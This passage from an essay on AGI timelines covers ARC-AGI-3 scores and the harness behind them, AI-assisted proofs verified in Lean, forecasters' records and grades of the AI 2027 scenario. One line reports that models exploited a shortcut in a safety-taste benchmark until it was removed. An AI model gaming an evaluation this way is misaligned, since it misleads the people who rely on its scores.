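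The limits on chips and power matter most for the middle cluster of forecasts. A forecast of SAR in 2027 will prove right or wrong before those limits take effect, but a forecast for 2032 based on steady trends depends on those trends continuing through years when compute growth is likely to slow. Forecasters in the middle cluster who haven't allowed for this slowdown should move their medians later, perhaps to the mid-2030s.

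| Limit | Forecasts it would delay most | Forecasts it leaves mostly untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power, from about 2029 | Middle forecasts based on steady trends | SAR in 2027; long forecasts based on a missing discovery |
| Investors' money | Middle forecasts, and short ones if spending falls in 2027 | Long forecasts that already assume slower revenue growth, such as Erdil's |
| Cost of running models | Short and middle forecasts of milestones that include cost | Long forecasts |
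| Data from real work | TED-AI in the short and middle clusters | AC and SAR |
| Deliberate slowdown | Short forecasts of what will happen | Forecasts of what is feasible |

None of the physical limits puts the median forecast for AGI after 2040 without a further assumption, such as a low chance that each tenfold increase in compute leads to AGI. A binding international agreement could by itself delay AGI that long, but the delay would not be evidence for or against Erdil's or LeCun's views of the technology.

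## Have current systems met a limit that more training cannot pass?

Many claims by critics about what current systems lack imply predictions. If the systems can't handle unfamiliar problems, their scores on new kinds of puzzle should stay low no matter how much companies train them. If they only recombine what people already know, they shouldn't solve famous open problems. If they can't predict the results of their actions, they should need many more moves than a person to master a new game.

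Some predictions of this kind are on record, and in each case AI has since done, or appears to have done, what was not expected so soon. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054, as Todd reports. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast much faster progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". As late as October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao didn't expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzles, expected AI to keep needing more moves than people in unfamiliar games, even those it could finish.

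### Unfamiliar puzzles

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in one task or makes a rule depend on its context.

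ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize scores AI systems partly on how many actions they need, compared with the median person who completed the same level.

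| Test | When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | About 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of o3 | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Leading models | Under 5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
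| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores all come from the same test software. It took about five years for any model to score 76% on ARC-AGI-1, but only six months for the best score on ARC-AGI-3 to rise from almost nothing to 63%.

Chollet's objection to high scores on familiar kinds of test may still apply. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games behind these scores, but a company can train a model on thousands of similar ones, and outsiders can't tell how much of this training Astra had. But the original claim was that more training wouldn't help much with unfamiliar puzzles. If training on some games helps a model play games it has never seen, the model is already generalising a good deal.

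### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness, which is the same for every company, carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also carries forward the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and shortens long histories so the model can keep using them.

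| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row. Astra did better inside the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol got its score on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

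The harness can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI tried much the same two settings on Sol in July, and Sol's score tripled, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give only about 23%, far below Astra's 99.9%, so the model and the harness both made a large difference.

Whether software "supplies the ability" depends on what it contains. A harness that included a maze-solving program would do part of the puzzle, but the adapter contains nothing about the games. It gives the model access to its earlier observations and reasoning, which every human player also has. A person who forgot everything but their notes after each move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't reason. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing AI with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing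 models, and ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using that harness.

Whether an ability comes from the model or from the harness around it matters less for most timelines. A company deciding whether it could do without its software engineers will look at the whole system, including the harness. If a general memory feature can close a gap that looked like a missing ability, the gap was much easier to close than a forecast of 2040 or later assumes.

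### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, tests reasoning in a field where a program can check the answer. On Tier 4, its hardest set, the best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty questions may have caused some of the earlier failures.

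But somebody already knows the answer to every FrontierMath problem. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights. Open problems are a better test of new insight, and AI companies announced solutions to hundreds of them between September and November.

Most of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the problem people care about, so a person still has to do that.

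| Result | Machine check | Mathematicians' view | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Complete, in Lean | Confident because of Lean; slower to check the paper | Chose the problem after a rumour about other people's work; directed the agents |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October) | Many, but not all | Varies from one result to another | Unclear |
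| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | A certificate it depends on was still missing in late November | Not settled | Two mathematicians working with AI |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Complete, with several independent checkers | Very confident that it is correct; still working out how it works | Chose the approach and steered the work |

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

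The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a smooth flow in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they do, along with a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents in the work. The agents took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*.

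The proof shows less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the accompanying Lean code, proves two of the alternatives in the official description of the problem. Both allow the mathematician to choose a smooth outside force that acts on the fluid. This counts as an answer to the prize question, but it leaves open whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force. OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the prize. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quotes the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink, who didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper by hand.

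The proof's originality is also hard to judge. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, had already shown that a related set of equations breaks down. They built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Computational Complexity (2026) reports that they had Lean-verified proofs of the three results they made public. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the pair. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used what it learned about their work. OpenAI denied accessing their data and acknowledged that the pair's results came first, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. Even if OpenAI's agents saw none of the pair's work, people gave them a real advantage by identifying a problem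 that was ready to be solved.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming the stronger result, in which there is no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the paper's proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

OpenAI's October release was much broader, with 722 manuscripts. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results.

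The best known of them is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that they stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says OpenAI's proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Recombining existing ideas was therefore enough to prove a result that Keating had not expected to see proved in his lifetime.

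### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that it improved a related result, raising the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American commented in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. About three months later, Alpöge announced a proof. A failure by today's best model is therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit.

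Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the proof and the statement it proves, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

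The statement was easier to check because people had written it in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT found no errors in their own checks, and that Alpöge's much-quoted figure of 250,000 pages for the written version was a joke. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by December 1 nobody had completed an independent human review, but nobody had documented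 a fundamental error. Before awarding a Millennium Prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It hasn't decided how to treat a proof that relies so heavily on AI.

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and that he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument. Claude therefore did more than calculate for him, but it didn't meet SAR's requirement that the AI work alone.

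### Did AI invent anything?

Tao told Patel in March that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may contain such a connection. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein's account divides the argument into 15 steps and links the primes to elliptic curves, which belong to a different part of number theory. But Alpöge picked the direction, so we don't know how much of the idea came from Claude.

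The original code doesn't settle the question. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, and many of those are established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean, so a long proof can contain little that is new. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, while James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough.

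After the announcement, Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from what Alpöge and Claude did, and compared it to strip-mining. This is a serious criticism of how AI companies do mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about AI's ability, because a system can find a deep idea and explain it badly. If specialists read the shortened proof and find only a very long chain of known techniques, critics can still say that AI hasn't shown it can build theories, but the proof would show that AI can solve a famous problem without that ability.

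Zvi reports that by late November Anthropic had also claimed a proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, so the earlier result isn't a single lucky case.

Mathematics suits current systems unusually well, though, because Lean can easily reject thousands of wrong arguments. These results therefore weaken Marcus's doubt about mathematics more than Hassabis's doubt about hypotheses in the natural sciences.

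### World models and the physical world

LeCun's claim that LLMs can't predict the consequences of their actions fits badly with how Astra plays. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, it could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added the rules of combat and the movements of patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

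That is a world model in the ordinary sense, and Astra used it to plan. Marcus could reasonably point out that it consists of explicit symbols and rules, which he always said AI would need, but the network wrote those symbols itself, without anyone building them in.

ARC Prize warns that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. They are also played on grids, so they don't test LeCun's technical argument, which was about continuous video. When Meta released V-JEPA 2, it also published three tests of physical understanding from video. People scored roughly 85% to 95%, and the best models did clearly worse. V-JEPA 2, which uses the world-model approach LeCun offers as an alternative, was among the models that fell short. These results date from 2025, which is old by the standards of the field.

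### Sample efficiency and learning on the job

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. On this measure, AI does not need far more experience than people to learn a new task when the task is a small game.

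Chollet's definition also takes prior experience into account. People start with a lifetime of experience and Astra starts with training on more data than any person could read, so using the same number of moves doesn't show that they learn equally efficiently overall. ARC Prize also spent $18,817 on Astra's best run. It paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. That difference in cost matters for HLMI, which requires AI to be cheaper than people, but much less for a milestone like SAR.

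Learning on the job is the gap with the least direct evidence. Astra clearly learns within a game, and the difference between its two scores shows how much it gains from remembering. But a game is short, while an employee draws on months of experience. Software that keeps shortening its record of those months will lose details that turn out to matter. Patel's argument was about this longer kind of learning, which ARC-AGI-3 barely tests.

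A company could fairly easily test whether an agent learns on the job. It could give one agent three months of real assignments in a single department, letting it keep notes or retraining it on the results. It could then compare that agent on new assignments with a fresh copy that had only the department's written documents. If the experienced agent did no better, the gap between agents and employees in learning on the job would be real. If it improved as much as a new employee does in three months, Patel's original reason for predicting a later date would mostly disappear.

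### Tests that models still fail

Some recent failures involve writing and taste. Zvi quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has asked models to continue scenes from obscure detective novels and finds it very hard to get good prose. The models write better when she asks them to predict what comes next than when she asks them to write. This suggests that they already have part of the ability, and that later training or the way people ask keeps them from using it.

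Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures taste in AI safety research. Zvi reports that once Anthropic removes a shortcut that models can exploit, newer models score lower than older ones, and the newest score below chance. A model that knew nothing would score at chance, so a lower score means that the newer models consistently prefer different answers from the people who wrote the key. Zvi suggests that this may reflect a difference in research philosophy. The result is a bad sign for anyone who wants AI to choose safety projects, but it doesn't clearly prove that models can't learn taste.

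These failures come from fields where nobody has an easy and reliable way to check the answer. The cause could be poor feedback or something the architecture can't represent. A company could test this by paying good editors to judge a very large number of scenes and training models on their judgements. If the models still wrote badly, poor feedback probably wouldn't be the main cause.

| Claimed limit | Status in early December 2026 |
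|---|---|
| AI can't work out unfamiliar puzzles | Refuted for grid puzzles and small games |
| AI needs more attempts than people to learn a new task | Refuted for small games, if training beforehand doesn't count |
| AI can't help to solve famous open problems | Refuted in mathematics |
| AI can't invent new concepts | Open until specialists understand the recent proofs |
| AI can't predict the physical world well enough to act in it | Stands |
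| AI can't learn a job over months | Stands, with little direct testing |

### What counts as a new paradigm

The table leaves out the claim "Scaling up current systems won't produce AGI" because it has become nearly impossible to test. In 2022, a current system was a network trained mainly to predict text. Companies have since added long reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, tools, memory and agents that run for days. Someone who expected scaling to work can count these additions as scaling, since the underlying network is still a transformer and the gains still come largely from more computing power. A critic can say they are the additions critics had asked for. Reinforcement learning gives Sutton part of what he wanted, and Claude working with Lean is a fair example of Marcus's hybrids.

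If critics credit every success to the addition of a missing ingredient, and their opponents count every addition as a form of scaling, no result can count against either side. To make the critics' claim testable again, a critic would have to name an addition that companies don't yet use and a task that AI will fail until they do. LeCun comes closest, because he has specified both an architecture and the physical planning that he thinks requires it.

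For a forecast of 2040 or later, though, it doesn't matter much who wins the argument over the word. Suppose reasoning models were not a new paradigm. Then AI went from about 5% to 98% on ARC-AGI-1 without one, and critics need a new reason to think the remaining gaps are different. Now suppose they were. The transformer dates from 2017 and OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, so the wait was about seven years. If the next discovery also takes seven years on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times, the chance that it is still missing eight years from the start of 2027 is

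$$e^{-8/7} \approx 32\%$$

If human-level AI again follows five years after the new paradigm is discovered, this is also the chance that it arrives after 2039. So even someone certain that AI needs one more paradigm would put the median before 2040. If AI needs two more in sequence, the chance of arrival after 2039 rises to about 68%, which moves the median past that year. These estimates rest on a single seven-year wait, which is very little evidence, and AI may shorten the next wait. Still, the case for a date in the 2040s is stronger if several paradigms are missing than if only one is.

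## How earlier forecasts from each cluster have fared

Hardly any forecasts of human-level AI have reached their predicted dates, so anyone comparing forecasters' records has to use smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or an AI company's revenue. A good record on these questions is evidence for a forecaster's AGI date only if that date depends on the answers.

### What a short-range result can show

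A result changes the odds between two views of AI progress according to how strongly each view predicted it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{first view})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{second view})}$$

Suppose someone who expects AGI by 2030 gave AI a 30% chance of scoring as high as it did on a test, and someone who expects AGI after 2040 because he thinks AI will improve slowly gave it 5%. The score multiplies the odds of the early date relative to the late one by six. But a person can also expect AGI after 2040 because, like Erdil, he doesn't trust benchmarks. He could have given the score a 30% chance too, in which case it would be no evidence against his date.

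Forecasters' short-range accuracy has shown little connection to their long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Only about a tenth of the respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so the comparison is mostly between short and middle timelines.

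A forecaster's good record may not last a year. Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, but by early March 2026 her January forecast for the 50% time horizon already looked too low, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

On AI questions alone, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four tests, and AI experts had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But climate experts also expected more of their own technology than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate as a result. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01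 million. The AI experts may therefore have done better because people tend to be optimistic about their own field and optimism happened to be right for AI.

### Todd's scoring

Many of the forecasts that Todd scored in October 2026, including some of his own, came from the LEAP panel. The table adds the median expert's forecasts from the panel's own publications:

| Question | Forecasts | Result |
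|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% in September 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
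| Share of work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. However, several of these results are less clear-cut than they look.

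LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming contest problems. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for GPT-5.2 on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The organisers keep adding problems, so Todd may have used a different set. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, also reports a score of 53%, but only on medium-difficulty problems, when no model could solve any of the hard ones.

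Even the lower figure matches what the median expert expected for the end of 2030, though a reader noted under the institute's post that it means 5 problems out of 15. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI models had solved.

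Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems were corrected in June 2026. Todd's two scores come from before and after that correction, with 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version, and a score of 40% on it would be equivalent to about 70% on the new one. This is an extreme assumption, so the correction probably explains only a small part of the rise. Even allowing for the correction, the experts' forecasts were years too slow.

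The result for work is the most misleading. Murphy and colleagues had shown panelists a starting value of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a working paper, so people who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 expected the share to double. A later version of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the later figures are comparable, the share grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. The forecasters underestimated the share but overestimated its growth, so this isn't good evidence that AI spread faster than they expected.

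Revenue is stronger evidence, because forecasters in both the panel and Epoch's survey underestimated it. The median respondent in Epoch's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Of the respondents who gave an 80% interval, only 58% included the true value. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains some of the error, but even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

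This also counts against Patel's idea, quoted by Epoch, that AI gets more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Customers were paying for AI sooner than either group expected, although what they pay isn't the same as what they gain.

### Todd's own forecasts

Of Todd's five scored panel forecasts, two were far too slow and the other three had intervals that contained the result. His forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He also reviewed his March 2025 article on what a continuation of the trend would mean by the end of 2026. About three of its figures were on track and three or four were too slow. Todd chose which forecasts to review and has argued for short timelines, but he reports his errors in enough detail to make the review useful.

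He gives two reasons for them. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated how test scores rise. They tend to follow an S-curve, so steady improvement adds a constant amount each year to $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the score, rather than a constant number of percentage points. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is almost as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

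The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025. An equal increase in log-odds over the next year would take it to 96% by the end of 2026, which is close to what happened. But a forecaster using the same method could easily have predicted less. OpenAI had announced 24% for o3 in December 2024, and starting from that score would have given a forecast of only 60%.

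### Famous open problems

The misses in mathematics were larger. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI companies and mathematicians working with AI claimed such results less than two years after the survey, though the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't accepted any of them yet.

A forecast with a late median still implies some chance of an early result. If the chance is the same every year, a median 30 years away implies a 4.5% chance within two years. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which implies about 8% by the end of 2026 on the same assumption. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 for his own version of the question.

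All three therefore gave a result in 2026 less than a one-in-ten chance, and less still if they expected the yearly chance to rise over time. The 2026 result is substantial evidence against what those respondents believed about AI and mathematics. It is weaker evidence against their AGI dates, because someone could expect AI to automate law or management late for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

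The panel's broader forecasts will take longer to score. In 2025, the average expert gave a 28% chance that AI would level off near its 2025 abilities by 2030, and a 23% chance that it would progress rapidly. Levelling off already looks much less likely than 28%.

### How *AI 2027* has done

The authors of *AI 2027* have graded their own scenario several times. They express progress as a pace, so 65% means that ten months of real time brought about six and a half months of the scenario's progress. Counting from its publication in April 2025, their grades come to roughly this:

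| When graded | What they graded | Result | Position relative to the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Average of many measures | 65% of its pace | 3.5 months behind |
| August 2026 | Average of many measures | 70% to 90% of its pace | 2 to 5 months behind |
| November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration only | 1.7x | 5 months ahead |

The first two grades average very different results. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. But the company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario, and the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of Lifland and Kokotajlo's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve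 they had published, which contained an error.

The grade rose between February and August partly because the method changed and partly because progress sped up. The AI Futures Project dropped some older predictions from the August comparison, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, where SWE-bench scores had fallen short of the forecast. Todd notes that by September Anthropic, the largest AI company, was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

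The November claim doesn't contradict the earlier grades, because AI-driven acceleration can be ahead of the scenario while the average measure is behind. In August, though, AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures furthest behind. Lifland and colleagues also based the November claim on METR's central estimate for Anthropic. At METR's low value of 1.3x, AI would be speeding up software progress by about 1.5x if software supplies half of normal progress. The scenario predicted that level for early 2026, so Anthropic would be most of a year behind it.

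The scenario's other predictions have a mixed record. Its authors think it correctly predicted that coding agents would become much more useful while general personal assistants struggled to find users, and that Chinese models would be about six months behind. It wrongly predicted that by mid-2026 China would have consolidated its AI projects and the leading US company would be secure against well-resourced criminals. Its largest error was in predicting public concern about AI, at least on the survey question its authors had chosen.

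The main test will come in 2027, when the scenario has AI progressing from automated coding to superintelligence. Even then, the result may be inconclusive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) made the forecast behind the scenario conditional on no government or self-imposed slowdown. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, so if no superhuman coder appears in 2027, people could dispute whether that condition held.

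In the middle cluster, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance at the start of 2025 that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August, after GPT-5, he lowered this to about 15% because progress had ruled out some of the fastest paths. By spring 2026 he was back to 25%, this time for full automation by mid-2028. His August revision was reasonable given the evidence he had, but eight months of ordinary progress turned out to be a poor guide for a forecast four years ahead.

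### Company leaders' missed dates

In Todd's scoring, things that company leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher picture of prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and counted four as missed:

- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
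- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.

These misses differ a lot in size. If TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027, Musk will have been two years early, and more if it arrives later. Amodei's prediction nearly came true at his own company. Observer (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, put AI's share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put it at over 80% for May. Neither figure covers the rest of the software industry, so the original prediction still failed, but Todd's rule of adding up to a year would have worked fairly well for Anthropic.

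At Davos that month, Amodei made the bolder prediction that the industry was 6 to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. The 12 months end in January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks, so this prediction will probably also be wrong unless other companies' agents are far more reliable.

Predictions about jobs have done worse than predictions about ability. The number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The Ledger graded Hinton on this headcount, which is a better test of his advice about training radiologists than of his claim about AI's performance. Among the agents Altman predicted, OpenAI's browser and its shopping feature with Walmart disappointed, but coding agents sold very well.

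Observer argues that AI is already hurting people at the start of their careers, and cites a US unemployment rate of 5.7% for recent graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. But this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other causes. Todd sees no large effect on total output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption would be slow has therefore held up so far. This doesn't help much in choosing between AGI dates, because Todd expected the same even though he thought AGI could arrive by 2030.

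### Can anyone score the sceptics?

Scorecards of public claims are biased against optimists at this stage. A prediction that AI will do something by 2025 can be marked wrong as soon as 2025 ends, but a prediction that human-level AI is at least ten years away can be marked wrong early only if human-level AI arrives. The Ledger therefore lists LeCun's as pending. Similarly, someone who says every January that AGI won't come this year will be right every year until it arrives, which is the year when being right matters most.

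Marcus has given one clear date, no AGI before January 2029. If he is right, he will deserve only modest credit, because many people with short timelines also thought this was the likelier outcome. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving by then, and so a 72% chance of not arriving. If it doesn't arrive, the odds will shift from Kokotajlo's early-2026 view towards Marcus's by a factor of 1/0.72, or about 1.4. AI Futures forecasts now give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it doesn't, that would be stronger evidence for Marcus, shifting the odds by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.9. If AGI arrives before 2029, that alone will refute his forecast.

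Sceptical statements without dates can be scored when they imply that something is very unlikely. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", and although he gave no probability, he was wrong on any ordinary reading. The claim that scaling won't lead to AGI is too vague to score even this way. Optimists can be just as vague. Nobody can mark Altman wrong for saying that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon".

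Several of the dates sceptics have given for narrower abilities have been too late. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that an analysis in July suggested AI had matched superforecasters.

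Human professionals aren't clearly behind the best bots yet. On Metaculus's summer 2026 questions, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 at about 20 points. Cowen's forecast was much closer than Silver's.

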